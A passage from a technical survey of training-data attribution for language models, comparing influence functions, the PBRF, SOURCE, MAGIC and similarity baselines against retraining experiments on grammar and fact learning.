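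That interpretation is hard to square with the arithmetic. Two methods put a share of $(1 + \tau)/2$ of all pairs in the same order, where $\tau$ is Kendall's rank correlation, so a correlation near zero means agreement on about half of them. Their predictor can do better than this because it fits a separate weight for each query, and the weight can be negative. It can then score well by reversing a ranking, with an accuracy of about

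$$\frac{1 + |\tau|}{2}.$$

An accuracy of 0.8 requires a $\tau$ of about 0.6 or −0.6, so if the average $\tau$ is close to zero, large positive and negative correlations on different queries, datasets or models must be cancelling out. A user who didn't know the sign for a given query couldn't use one method in place of the other.

They also inspected the nearest neighbours of 60 documents under four of the methods. BM25 often matched repeated prompt templates. The raw gradient, RepSim and an embedding model sometimes grouped refusals with statements about the model's knowledge cutoff, although their topics were unrelated. Both are fixed responses that don't involve solving a task, so the grouping may reflect a similarity in behaviour that word overlap can't detect.

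The study doesn't compare any method with retraining, so it can't show which family is right, and two methods that agree could share the same error. But agreement across families is low, so RepSim probably scores higher on category tests because resemblance raises scores on those tests, not because it approximates influence functions.

### Which kind of score wins on which kind of test

The table compares the best similarity score in each experiment with the best gradient or influence score. Higher is better, except for the share of false answers remaining.

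| Kind of test | Experiment and measure | Similarity | Gradient or influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same category as the query | Li and colleagues, 20 harmful of 250 on Llama2, accuracy | **RepSim, 97.7%** | DataInf, 7.3% |
| Same kind of unsafe text | Jiao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B without refusals, AUPRC | **RepSim, 0.989** | LESS, 0.627 |
| States the fact, with shared wording | CATT, Rule Routings, recall | **BM25, 1.00** | EK-FAC, 0.19, or 0.55 with corrections |
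| States the fact, with altered names | Jiao and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B, recall at 50 | RepSim, 0.552 | **Gradient cosine, 0.584** |
| Trains a better model | Jiao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | **RDS+, 62.4%** | LESS, 60.0% |
| Predicts retraining on random halves | *LoRIF*, GPT-2 small, LDS | RepSim, 0.010 | **EK-FAC, 0.394** |
| Raises the answer's probability in one step | *LoRIF*, OLMo-3-7B, tail-patch score | RepSim, 0.144% | **LoRIF, 0.986%** |
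| Weakens facts when deleted | Repetition on FTRACE-TREX, drop in points | BM25, 15 | **EK-FAC with corrections, 46** |
| Removes false answers when deleted | Jiao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, share remaining | RepSim, 0.202 | **Gradient cosine, 0.010** |

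## Where the prediction error of influence functions comes from

EK-FAC had the highest LDS in the GPT-2 experiments, but it reached only 0.394. Retraining noise explains part of the shortfall. The rest could arise because a derivative taken at the finished model doesn't predict retraining well, or only because the usual methods compute that derivative roughly.

In their 2022 paper, Bae and colleagues separated these possibilities by turning retraining into an influence function one change at a time, measuring how far each change moved the model's outputs:

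1. Retrain from the original initialisation without the example. This is a cold start.
2. Continue training the finished model without the example instead. The difference from the cold start is the warm-start gap.
3. Penalise distance from the finished model's parameters, as damping implicitly does. This adds the proximity gap.
4. Replace the training loss with a penalty for changing the finished model's predictions. This adds the non-convergence gap.
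5. Replace the network's outputs with a linear approximation and the loss with a quadratic one. This adds the linearisation error.
6. Solve the resulting equations approximately, with LiSSA. This adds the solver error.

The word "gap" marks a change in what the calculation estimates, and "error" marks an inaccuracy in estimating it.

### Cold and warm starts

The warm-start gap can be large. Suppose a model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, which both start at 0, and two training documents with losses $(a-2)^2$ and $(b-3)^2$. Training on both documents gives $a = 2$ and $b = 3$. Without the second document, $b$ would have stayed at 0, and the loss on that document would be 9 instead of 0.

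Continuing to train the finished model without the second document (a warm start) doesn't change $b$, because the loss on the remaining document doesn't depend on $b$. The influence function also predicts no change, since the gradient of the loss on a perfectly fitted document is zero. Its prediction therefore matches the warm start but misses the entire effect of retraining from scratch.

Large networks usually have many equally good solutions, and the one they reach depends on their starting weights. The two procedures can therefore produce different models, whereas they would produce the same one if the remaining data determined a single best model.

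### The proximal Bregman response function

Stopping training early causes a different problem. Suppose the training data are 100 numbers with a mean of 4, and the model is a single number $\theta$ with squared loss. Training stops when $\theta$ is 3, and one of the 100 numbers is 13.

Continuing to train without the 13 raises $\theta$ to 3.91. But continuing with all 100 numbers would have raised it to 4, so the rise comes from the extra training, and removing the 13 lowers the final value by 0.09. An experimenter who compared only the models before and after would wrongly conclude that removing the 13 raises $\theta$.

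Bae and colleagues avoid this by changing the objective so that the finished model, with parameters $\theta^s$, is already at its minimum. The result is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For removing the example $z_m$, it is

$$\arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta, \theta^s) \;-\; \frac{1}{N} L(z_m, \theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta^s\rVert^2 .$$

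$D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, a measure of how far the model's output on example $i$ has moved from its old output. If $y$ is the new output and $y^s$ the old one, then

$$D_i = L_i(y) - L_i(y^s) - \nabla L_i(y^s)^\top (y - y^s).$$

This is zero when the output hasn't changed. For the usual language-modelling loss, minimising it amounts to training on the model's old probabilities instead of the actual next tokens.

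The PBRF starts from the final parameters and changes them so that the model does worse on one document, while keeping its predictions and parameters close to the original ones. Retraining trains a new model without the document and does not keep it close to the original.

In the example with 100 numbers and no damping, the PBRF minimises $(\theta - 3)^2 - (13 - \theta)^2/100$. The minimum is at $\theta = 2.90$, a fall of 0.101 from 3. The influence function computed at $\theta = 3$ predicts a fall of 0.100. Neither figure includes the rise from longer training.

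The agreement is close because the influence function is the PBRF's derivative. At $\theta^s$ the divergence term has zero gradient, and its matrix of second derivatives is exactly the Gauss–Newton Hessian $G$. Giving the document slightly less weight therefore moves the parameters in proportion to $(G + \lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z_m, \theta^s)$, which is the damped formula. *Steering by Influence* (2026), a paper on steering models through their internal activations, treats this formula as an exact influence on the PBRF rather than an approximate influence on retraining. Grosse and colleagues also use the PBRF as the target of their influence functions for large language models, so a high score in their work predicts the effect of this small change in weight.

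### The size of each gap

To measure the gaps, Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, from each of several tasks. The table gives the average distance between the outputs before and after each change. The units differ between tasks, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
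| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression, cancer diagnosis | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Small network, clothing images | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, digits | 20.74 | 14.33 | 11.41 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-20, digits | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Two-layer transformer, news text | 57.93 | 30.76 | 61.68 | 5.00 | 3.32 |

For the neural networks, the gaps are far larger than the errors. In the transformer, the only language model, linearisation and solver error make up about 5% of the sum of the five distances. This sum is an upper bound on the total distance, since the changes can partly cancel. The non-convergence gap is the largest, which fits the team's decision to stop training after ten epochs because the model started to overfit.

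Some of the warm-start gap may be noise, even though the cold-start runs used the same initialisation and, for the original number of epochs, the same batch order.

For test loss, too, influence estimates across five networks trained on digits had correlations between −0.55 and 0.45 with the effects of cold-start retraining, and between 0.81 and 0.99 with the PBRF. With only 20 removals per network, the cold-start correlations are too imprecise to rank the networks. The rank correlation with the PBRF was sometimes weaker, at 0.52 for one convolutional network, so a few large effects may account for some of the agreement. Bae and colleagues don't report these correlations for the transformer.

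They also tested a simple correction for longer training. Starting from the finished model, they continued training once with all the data and once without the example, then took the difference. On four datasets, this difference had correlations of 0.52 to 0.92 with the influence estimates, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 without the correction. Much of the apparent failure of influence functions in these experiments therefore came from not subtracting the effect of extra training.

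Stronger damping reduces the linearisation and solver errors but widens the proximity gap. Removing more data widens the warm-start gap and sharply increases the linearisation error. Wider networks have less linearisation error because their outputs respond more linearly to changes in the parameters.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are not inherently fragile and that the PBRF could replace leave-one-out retraining as the standard for judging them. This is reasonable for some purposes, such as finding mislabeled data. When a tenth of the labels in a set of digit images were random, the 20% of images with the highest PBRF scores included over 80% of the wrong labels.

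However, agreement with the PBRF shows only that the calculation is accurate, not that a document taught the model something. In the example with $a$ and $b$, the damped PBRF also leaves $b$ at 3, although the model would never have learned that value without the second document. Someone who wants to know what a model would be like without a document still needs to compare the prediction with the result of retraining.

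### How much the curvature estimate matters

The solver errors in the table come from small models on which LiSSA could run for 5,000 or 10,000 updates. For large language models, researchers usually use EK-FAC or a rougher approximation, so the error from approximating the curvature could be much larger than the errors in the table.

A better curvature estimate may not improve predictions of retraining, because the influence function formula describes a different intervention. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *Better Hessians Matter*, breaking the standard approximation into steps. Replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton Hessian drops the curvature of the network itself and keeps only that of the loss. Treating the network's layers separately drops the interactions between them. K-FAC then assumes that each layer's inputs are independent of the gradients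 at its outputs, and EK-FAC corrects some of the resulting error.

K-FAC's assumption that inputs and output gradients are independent can be badly wrong. Take a single weight whose gradient is its input times the gradient at its output. Suppose that on half the examples the squared input is 2 and the squared output gradient is 0, and on the other half the values are swapped. The weight's gradient is always 0, so its curvature, approximated as the average squared gradient, is also 0. K-FAC instead multiplies the averages of the two squared values and gets $1 \times 1 = 1$. With damping of 0.1, the inverse should be 10, but K-FAC gives 0.91. EK-FAC averages the squared products and gets the right answer here. It can't correct every error, because it changes only the curvature along K-FAC's directions, not the directions themselves.

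Hong and colleagues trained small networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, varying the training length and the networks' depth and width. Better approximations of the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores. The largest drop in score quality came from K-FAC's wrong curvature values, which EK-FAC corrects. This is good evidence that accurate curvature matters in small image classifiers, but none of the networks was a language model.

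The evidence from language models is more mixed. Sindlinger and colleagues found no clear benefit from EK-FAC's correction on GPT-2-type models and used plain K-FAC instead. They applied it to compressed gradients, though, and checked whether the top-ranked examples had a relevant property rather than whether the scores predicted the outputs of retrained models. Similarly, accounting for curvature barely helped to find unsafe examples in DATE-LM, but it clearly helped on the GPT-2 LDS and FTRACE-TREX removal tests. So far, then, curvature has helped language-model attribution mainly on tests that involve retraining. (The argument that the damped inverse Hessian is nearly the identity would predict no benefit anywhere.)

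### Splitting training into segments

An influence score computed only from the final model does not account for the path training took to reach it, no matter how accurate the curvature estimate is. SOURCE, a segment-based method from Bae and colleagues, uses saved checkpoints to recover some of that information.

Suppose that leaving out a document at some step shifts the parameters slightly. Along a direction with curvature $\sigma$, each later step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the shift by $1 - \eta\sigma$, so after $K$ steps the fraction that remains is about

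$$e^{-\eta K \sigma}.$$

Later training erases a document's effect on the parameters much faster in directions where the loss has high curvature. After 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, less than 1% of the shift remains where the curvature is 0.5, while 99% remains where it is 0.001.

SOURCE computes the shift that a document causes within each segment of training, multiplies it by the fraction that survives each later segment, and adds up the results. With a single segment, SOURCE is close to an ordinary damped influence function.

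The segments matter most when training departs furthest from the assumptions of the standard derivation. In two experiments with only three epochs of training on partly corrupted data, SOURCE had the highest LDS, and influence functions had a lower LDS than TracIn. SOURCE also did well at identifying which images from a first training set had affected the final model after the network was trained on a second set. Ordinary influence functions cannot represent the order of training.

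Those experiments used images and tabular data. The language-modelling test fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText-2, and SOURCE again had a higher LDS than influence functions, TracIn and RepSim. The team typically used six checkpoints in three segments. With that setup, SOURCE needs about six times as much compute as EK-FAC influence functions, and a variant that averages the parameters within each segment needs about three times as much.

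SOURCE also needs checkpoints from training. If the developer of an open model released only the final parameters, researchers can apply SOURCE to their own fine-tuning runs but not to the original pretraining.

### Differentiating through the whole run

MAGIC, from Ilyas and Engstrom, replaces SOURCE's averages with the exact derivative for one training run whose randomness is fixed. It works backwards through training:

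1. Compute the gradient of the measured output with respect to the final state, which includes the parameters and the optimiser's running averages.
2. Go back one step, reload the earlier state and the batch, and compute how each example's weight in that batch affected the output through that step.
3. Convert the gradient into one for the earlier state, and repeat until the beginning of training.
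4. Add up each example's contributions from all the steps.

Saving every intermediate state would take too much space, so MAGIC saves a few and recomputes the others. For $T$ training steps, it stores on the order of $\log T$ states and performs on the order of $T \log T$ steps. *Bergson*, an open-source attribution library (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), adds a version that stores about $\sqrt{T}$ states and needs computation proportional only to $T$. For 10,000 steps, this version stores on the order of a hundred states rather than a dozen, but recomputes much less.

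Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B with LoRA on about 300,000 instruction examples. They then retrained it repeatedly, each time leaving out a different random 1% of the examples, and measured the loss on 32 MMLU questions. MAGIC's predictions had an LDS of 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the losses almost exactly, which the LDS doesn't test. TRAK's and EK-FAC's predictions were of the wrong order of magnitude, so the team had to rescale them to show them on the same plot.

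Quirke and colleagues provide the most useful comparison because they ran four methods on the same models. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText, retrained it 400 times for validation and averaged the correlations over 50 test texts. This was an LDS test on groups of examples, so it doesn't show how well the methods predict the effect of removing a single example.

| Method | LDS | Pearson correlation | How it treats training |
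| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAGIC | 0.983 | 0.979 | Exact derivative through every step |
| SOURCE | 0.387 | 0.431 | A few segments |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 | 0.295 | Final model only |
| TrackStar | 0.184 | 0.206 | Final model only, compressed gradients |

All four methods add up scores for individual examples, and MAGIC could not have reached 0.983 this way if the true effects were far from additive. The low scores of EK-FAC and SOURCE therefore come mostly from errors in their estimates of each example's effect, not from the assumption that small effects add up. SOURCE uses the same curvature approximation as EK-FAC but scores higher, which suggests that following the training path helps, though it closes less than half of the gap to MAGIC.

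The comparison somewhat favours MAGIC, because the target is one training run and only MAGIC uses that run's exact data order. EK-FAC might do better at predicting the average over many seeds.

### The cost of an exact derivative

MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each query, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Fifty queries therefore require the computation of 150 to 250 training runs, not far below the 400 runs that Quirke and colleagues used to check the answers. For a pretrained model, even one query would take as much computation as several pretraining runs.

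For a single query, MAGIC can still be faster than TRAK and EK-FAC. On an image classifier, it took 15 minutes on one GPU, and they took 20 to 100 times as long. But MAGIC's running time grows in proportion to the number of queries, while theirs barely grows. Sindlinger and colleagues left MAGIC and SOURCE out of their pretraining experiments because both scale poorly to many queries.

Making training smooth enough for MAGIC can also take work. Ilyas and Engstrom add a small constant inside a square root in the Adam optimiser to stop the derivatives from exploding, and Quirke and colleagues call this constant a sensitive setting. Another workaround is to train normally for a few hundred steps and differentiate only through the remaining steps, but then MAGIC can't attribute anything to the documents used in those first steps.

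### What near-perfect prediction of small removals means

MAGIC's result is strong evidence that linear prediction works close to the full dataset. Removing a random 1% of the fine-tuning data changes the loss by almost exactly the sum of the individual examples' first-order effects. The idea behind influence functions therefore works in this setting if the derivative is correct. Ilyas and Engstrom found that accuracy declined as they removed more data, up to 20%, as expected of a linear approximation.

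Even at 1%, the result doesn't mean that MAGIC can predict the effect of every small removal. A random 1% subset contains both of two redundant documents only about once in 10,000 draws, so a method that failed to predict the effect of removing both could still have an LDS near 1.

Quirke and colleagues did try one targeted removal. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA on 130 million tokens, mostly related to biosecurity, and used MAGIC to score individual tokens for their effect on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the 10% of tokens that MAGIC ranked highest raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. The tokens MAGIC ranked highest therefore mattered, but the researchers didn't compare MAGIC with EK-FAC or with simply removing tokens that look like biosecurity text.

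All of the language-model results are for fine-tuning, where training is short and starts from a pretrained model. Pretraining starts from random parameters, takes far more steps and changes the parameters much more, so the effects of documents may be less linear and the derivatives may be harder to keep stable. No one has yet shown that MAGIC predicts the results of retraining this well at pretraining scale.

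Success on one fixed run also doesn't show how a document affects the average model. In principle, averaging MAGIC's predictions over many seeds would give that effect, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues' concrete experiment suggests this can work. But each additional seed requires another training run, plus another backward pass for every query.

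## Retraining without a property of the corpus

An evaluator testing attribution on pretraining can usually do only a few runs. One good use of them is to train one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without any sentence that has some property, such as a grammatical construction or the name of a city. Comparing the two models shows whether the first learned the related behaviour from those sentences. The evaluator can then check whether attribution methods rank those sentences highest.

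### The design

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions this way:

1. Choose a property $X$ and split the corpus into $D_X$, the sentences that have it, and $D_{\text{base}}$, the rest.
2. Train one model on the whole corpus and another on $D_{\text{base}}$ alone.
3. Give both models pairs of sentences, one correct and one incorrect. A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability.
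4. Keep only the pairs that the full model passes and the filtered model fails.
5. For each of these pairs, rank the training sentences by attribution score and count how many of the top ten belong to $D_X$. This is the precision at 10.

Fact tracing has no equivalent of the fourth step, which provides some evidence that $D_X$ as a whole made the difference.

The team trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. Models trained on up to 1.3 billion tokens had 125 million parameters, and those trained on 5.6 billion had 356 million. The attribution methods were TrackStar, K-FAC and GradSim (the cosine between gradients, with no curvature correction), with BM25 as the baseline. Scoring the full corpus would have taken too much computation, so the team scored a sample of five million sentences.

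They studied four grammatical phenomena:

- **Existential "there" with a quantifier:** "There are few cars" is correct and "There are all cars" is not.
- **Reflexives:** "The boy hurt himself" is correct and "The boy hurt herself" is not.
- **Wh-islands:** "Which girls ran?" is correct and "Which ran girls?" is not.
- **Negative polarity items**, words such as "anymore" that usually need a negation or a question: "I'm not playing anymore" is correct and "I'm playing anymore" is not.

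Most of the pairs came from BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar.

### The influence contrast

A training sentence can score highly for "The boy hurt himself" because it is about boys or injuries. To cancel out such effects, Sindlinger and colleagues subtract the sentence's score for the incorrect member of the pair. If $\mathcal{I}(z, s)$ is the influence of training sentence $z$ on the query $s$, the influence contrast is

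$$\Delta\mathcal{I}(z) = \mathcal{I}(z, s^+) - \mathcal{I}(z, s^-),$$

where $s^+$ is the correct sentence and $s^-$ the incorrect one.

Suppose "The boy cut his knee" scores 0.30 for the correct sentence and 0.29 for the incorrect one, while "He taught himself to read" scores 0.12 and 0.03. Ranking by the score for the correct sentence alone puts the knee sentence first, but ranking by contrast (the first score minus the second) puts the reflexive sentence first, because its contrast is 0.09 and the knee sentence's is 0.01.

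For an ordinary influence function, the contrast equals the influence on the difference between the two losses, because the formula is linear in the query's gradient:

$$\Delta\mathcal{I}(z) = \big(\nabla L(s^+) - \nabla L(s^-)\big)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z).$$

The sign of that difference determines whether the model passes the pair, so the contrast measures an output much closer to the tested behaviour than the loss on one sentence is. The identity holds only loosely here because the experiments use cosines, which scale each query gradient to the same length before the subtraction.

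Someone investigating a real output usually has no incorrect counterpart to subtract. Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave similar results for existential "there", wh-islands and facts, but it recovered far fewer of the filtered sentences for reflexives and negative polarity items. The results for those two phenomena therefore depend on having the incorrect counterpart.

### Results for grammar

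The table is for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens. Only the full model passes the "lost" pairs, which are the ones the test uses, and only the filtered model passes the "gained" pairs. Each phenomenon had 1,000 pairs, except for negative polarity items, which had 100. The last three columns give precision at 10, in percent, using the influence contrast.

| Phenomenon | Accuracy, full → filtered (%) | Lost | Gained | K-FAC | TrackStar | GradSim |
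| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existential "there" | 98.1 → 91.3 | 69 | 1 | 85.5 | 77.8 | 76.7 |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0 → 54.0 | 33 | 1 | 50.9 | 45.2 | 34.5 |
| Wh-islands | 58.7 → 44.5 | 191 | 49 | 50.4 | 15.4 | 37.1 |
| Reflexives | 75.0 → 49.9 | 354 | 103 | 30.3 | 20.1 | 11.9 |

K-FAC did best on all four. GradSim had more than twice TrackStar's precision on wh-islands, although the paper describes GradSim as consistently the weakest. This result is relevant to how useful curvature corrections are, because TrackStar includes one and GradSim doesn't.

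BM25 recovered reflexives perfectly, matched K-FAC on wh-islands and did worse on the other two. Its perfect score probably comes from how the team defined $D_X$. They filtered for reflexives by matching words, so any sentence containing "himself" belongs to $D_X$. The two sentences in a reflexive pair differ only in the reflexive, so BM25's contrast is effectively a search for that word. They also filtered for negative polarity items by word, but both sentences in those pairs contain the item. The subtraction therefore cancels it, and BM25 searches for the negation instead.

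The gained pairs give a rough estimate of the noise. The two models started from the same initialisation but had different data orders, so some pairs would change from right to wrong even without filtering. If chance changed roughly as many pairs in each direction, it would account for about 100 of the 354 lost reflexive pairs. At 68 million tokens, the filtered model was more accurate on reflexives than the full one (61.7% against 58.1%), yet 276 pairs still met the criterion for the test. Precision on reflexives was higher at the small budgets than at the large ones. Attribution therefore found sentences with reflexives even where removing them had no clear effect, which suggests that it was partly detecting resemblance.

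The team also compared precision on pairs the model had learned from $D_X$ with precision on pairs it hadn't. Precision was higher on the learned pairs under nearly every definition of learning they tried, as it should be if attribution reflects what the model learned. But the gap was small for reflexives and wh-islands.

The way the models score sentences also affects the results. Longer sentences tend to have lower total probability, and dividing by length changes which pairs a model passes. With length-adjusted scores, K-FAC's precision rises from 30% to 46% on reflexives and falls from 51% to 28% on negative polarity items. The figure for negative polarity items comes from only eight pairs. Even with 33 pairs, the standard error could be as large as nine points.

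The two syntactic filters had errors too. The team checked each by hand on 100 candidate sentences. The filter for existential "there" found 78% of the true cases, and 93% of the sentences it selected were correct. For wh-islands, both figures were 62%. An attribution method gets no credit for ranking a missed case first and undeserved credit for ranking a wrongly selected sentence first. Missed cases also stay in the filtered corpus, which may be why the model retrained on it still scored 91% on existential "there".

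### What the rest of the top ten contains

Many of K-FAC's other top-ranked sentences had part of the property. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it has a masculine pronoun that refers back to a boy. For negative polarity items, some top-ranked sentences had a negation without the item or the item without a negation. Such sentences could well teach part of the grammar, but the experiment didn't test the effect of removing them separately.

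Most of the retrieved sentences that had the full property closely matched the query. In the largest model, 96% of the $D_X$ sentences that K-FAC retrieved for reflexives contained the same reflexive as the query. The corresponding figures were 99% for wh-islands, 89% for existential "there" and 79% for negative polarity items. So K-FAC seldom retrieved a training sentence with "themselves" for a query with "himself", even though both follow the same rule.

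### Facts that survive the filter

For facts, the team used BEAR, a benchmark of relations between two entities, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. Each fact has three wordings and 5 to 60 possible answers. They counted a fact as learned only if the correct answer ranked first under all three wordings. They limited the test to facts whose two entities appear together in at least ten training sentences. Only 601 facts met this condition in Common Corpus, so they also trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia, where 3,221 facts met it.

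For every fact the full model learned, the filter removed all the sentences it could find that named both entities. It also removed sentences naming only one of them if that entity appeared in fewer than 30,000 sentences. Without this limit, the filter would have deleted every mention of France to remove a single fact about it. In total, the filter removed 0.6% of the sentences in Common Corpus and 1.2% of those in Wikipedia.

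| Corpus | Accuracy, full → filtered (%) | Both models right | Only full model right | Only filtered model right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common Corpus | 18.8 → 15.1 | 61 | 52 | 30 |
| Wikipedia | 20.5 → 17.3 | 398 | 261 | 158 |

Accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 points, which understates the effect. The full Wikipedia model had learned only 659 facts, and the filtered model missed 261 (40%) of them. It also got 158 facts right that the full model had missed, which offset much of the loss. Sindlinger and colleagues think some of these gains came from removing competing answers. For example, with most mentions of Warsaw gone, the model could answer "Prague" when asked for the capital of the Czech Republic. Other gains and losses may be noise, since without a second full model it is unclear how many facts would change from retraining alone.

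Still, the filtered Wikipedia model kept 60% of the facts the full model had learned. It may have learned some of them from names the filter missed, or from the remaining mentions of common entities. It may also have guessed some correctly, since a model that gives "France" as the birthplace of anyone with a French-sounding name will often be right without learning anything about the person.

The 398 surviving facts are a problem for any test that treats sentences naming both entities as the cause of a correct answer, because the model could reach these answers without those sentences. The sentences may have contributed to the full model's answers, but they weren't necessary, which is consistent with the removal experiments on FTRACE-TREX.

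Restricting the test to facts that only the full model knows reduces this problem. Even on those facts, the best method, TrackStar, reached only 35% precision on Common Corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. In K-FAC's top ten for the Wikipedia facts, 66% of the sentences named only one of the two entities and 19% named both. About 22% were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The team blame the cosine for these, because a single name makes up a larger share of a short text's gradient.

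Precision is low partly because the measure counts a sentence as correct only if it names both entities, while the filter also removed many sentences that named only one. If removing the single-entity sentences caused the model to lose a fact, a method that ranked those sentences first would identify the cause but still score zero. The experiment removed both kinds of sentence together, so it can't show which kind mattered.

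The sampling has the opposite effect. For each fact, the team added all its supporting sentences to a fixed sample of five million others, about a fortieth of the remaining Wikipedia sentences. The supporting sentences therefore made up a far larger share of the sample than of the full corpus. For grammar, the sample kept the original proportions.

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) do much less retraining. They start from a checkpoint of an existing model and choose facts that the model learned before the next checkpoint. They then edit the documents from that interval, for instance so that "Paris" and "France" no longer appear together, and repeat that part of training. Editing keeps the amount of data roughly constant. However, the experiment measures only what the model learned in that interval, and the model may already have partly learned a fact from earlier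 documents.

They also found that neither co-occurring names nor standard text-retrieval methods fully explain what a model knows. Removing co-occurrences only partially suppressed fact learning, so Sindlinger and colleagues also removed single-entity sentences. The results of these two different interventions suggest that co-occurrence is an unreliable label for what caused a model to learn a fact.

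### Grammar learned from other constructions

Models can also learn a construction without any examples of it. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", in which "a" comes before a plural noun. They trained small models on a corpus of 100 million words, with and without the 2,448 sentences in which they had detected the construction. A model passed a test item if it scored the correct phrase higher than each of four corrupted versions, such as "a five beautiful days".

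Averaged over three seeds, accuracy was about 70% when the corpus included the construction and 47% when it didn't. The paper calculates chance accuracy as 6.25% by treating the four comparisons as independent. But a random ranking of five phrases would put the correct one first 20% of the time, so 20% is a safer baseline. Accuracy without the construction is still well above that.

Missed examples are unlikely to explain this. Misra and Mahowald's detector found 17 of 18 cases in a hand-checked sample. To test the effect of missed examples, they put 300 of the phrases into a scrambled word order, as if a filter for that order had missed 300 cases. This barely changed the models' accuracy on either word order.

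To find out where the knowledge came from, they then also removed related constructions that treat a plural quantity as a single unit, such as "a few days" and "five miles is a long way". Models trained without these gave much lower scores to examples of the original construction, which they had never encountered. Removing a larger amount of random text had less effect. Removing the related phrases also had less effect when the original construction stayed in the corpus, which is consistent with the two kinds of evidence being partly redundant.

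*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports a similar result for many constructions in BLiMP, using the filtering method that Patil and colleagues published the same year. Removing the direct examples of a construction generally lowered accuracy only a little, for both transformers and an older type of network. In another 2024 study, described by Sindlinger and colleagues, Oba and colleagues added invented words to the training data instead of removing text, and found less generalisation. Models learned how to use an invented word from direct examples but not from indirect ones. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that some of the success in filtering studies may come from word patterns left in the text after filtering. The two results may also be compatible, because knowing that a particular new word is feminine is different from knowing a general rule about word order.

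These studies establish that indirect evidence exists, but an experimenter has to guess what it is before removing it. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to search for this evidence. They trained five 67-million-parameter models on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 phenomena from BLiMP. For each phenomenon, they scored every sentence with EK-FAC, set aside the direct examples and took the 60,000 highest-ranked remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus.

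Their measured output is a single loss that compares correct and incorrect sentences. If $m$ is the log-probability of the correct sentence minus that of the incorrect one, the loss on a pair is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. A pair's weight in the gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the correct sentence, as with cross-entropy on a well-learned token. The weight is 0.5 when the model is undecided ($m = 0$) and less than 0.01 when $m = 5$, so the scores mostly reflect the pairs on which the model is weak.

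The team then retrained without the 60,000 sentences, keeping the same initialisation and data order. They tested the new models on pairs they hadn't used to choose the sentences. For all 15 phenomena and all five initialisations, accuracy fell further than after removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 points, with a median of about 12. Removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25 lowered accuracy less. Removing a phenomenon's own indirect evidence lowered its accuracy by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another phenomenon's lowered it by 0.3.

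This is much stronger evidence for EK-FAC than a high precision at 10 would be, because the team deleted the sentences the method chose and measured the effect. It also suggests that the precision test counts many useful sentences as mistakes. Direct examples made up a median of 5.7% of the 60,000 most influential sentences, so EK-FAC would have scored very low on a test that counted only those as correct.

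Results also depend on how an experimenter separates direct from indirect evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues tested reflexives with the same type of BLiMP sentence as Dai and colleagues, but counted every sentence with a reflexive as direct evidence. Dai and colleagues also required a relative clause inside the subject, as in "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves", so they counted "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" as indirect evidence. Retrieving the ESPN sentence would therefore be a success under the first definition and an error under the second. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging attribution by whether it leads to better pretraining decisions than simpler data-selection methods do with the same total resources.

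In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, the largest drops tended to be on phenomena that the models had barely learned, including one on which they were right only 31% of the time. On those phenomena, deleting the sentences may have affected the models' preferences about BLiMP's sentence templates more than their knowledge of grammar. The team also did not check by hand how many direct examples their filters had missed, so some of the "indirect" evidence may be direct.

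### Seeds and model size

Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model with a single seed. Dai and colleagues repeated everything with five initialisations, which took 270 retrained models and about 5,700 GPU-hours, even though the models had only 67 million parameters. Reproducing the experiments of Sindlinger and colleagues, which used larger models but far fewer runs, would take about 730 GPU-hours.

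The models in these grammar and fact-filtering experiments had at most 356 million parameters. Dai and colleagues cite Khaddaj and colleagues' finding that training data affects small and large models similarly, but the language-model part of that study compared whole corpora, not sets of sentences. Larger models may also draw on different evidence for the same behaviour. Even within the range Sindlinger and colleagues tested, K-FAC's top sentences for reflexives shifted from full examples towards partial matches as the training budget grew.

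## What influence functions have been said to show about large models

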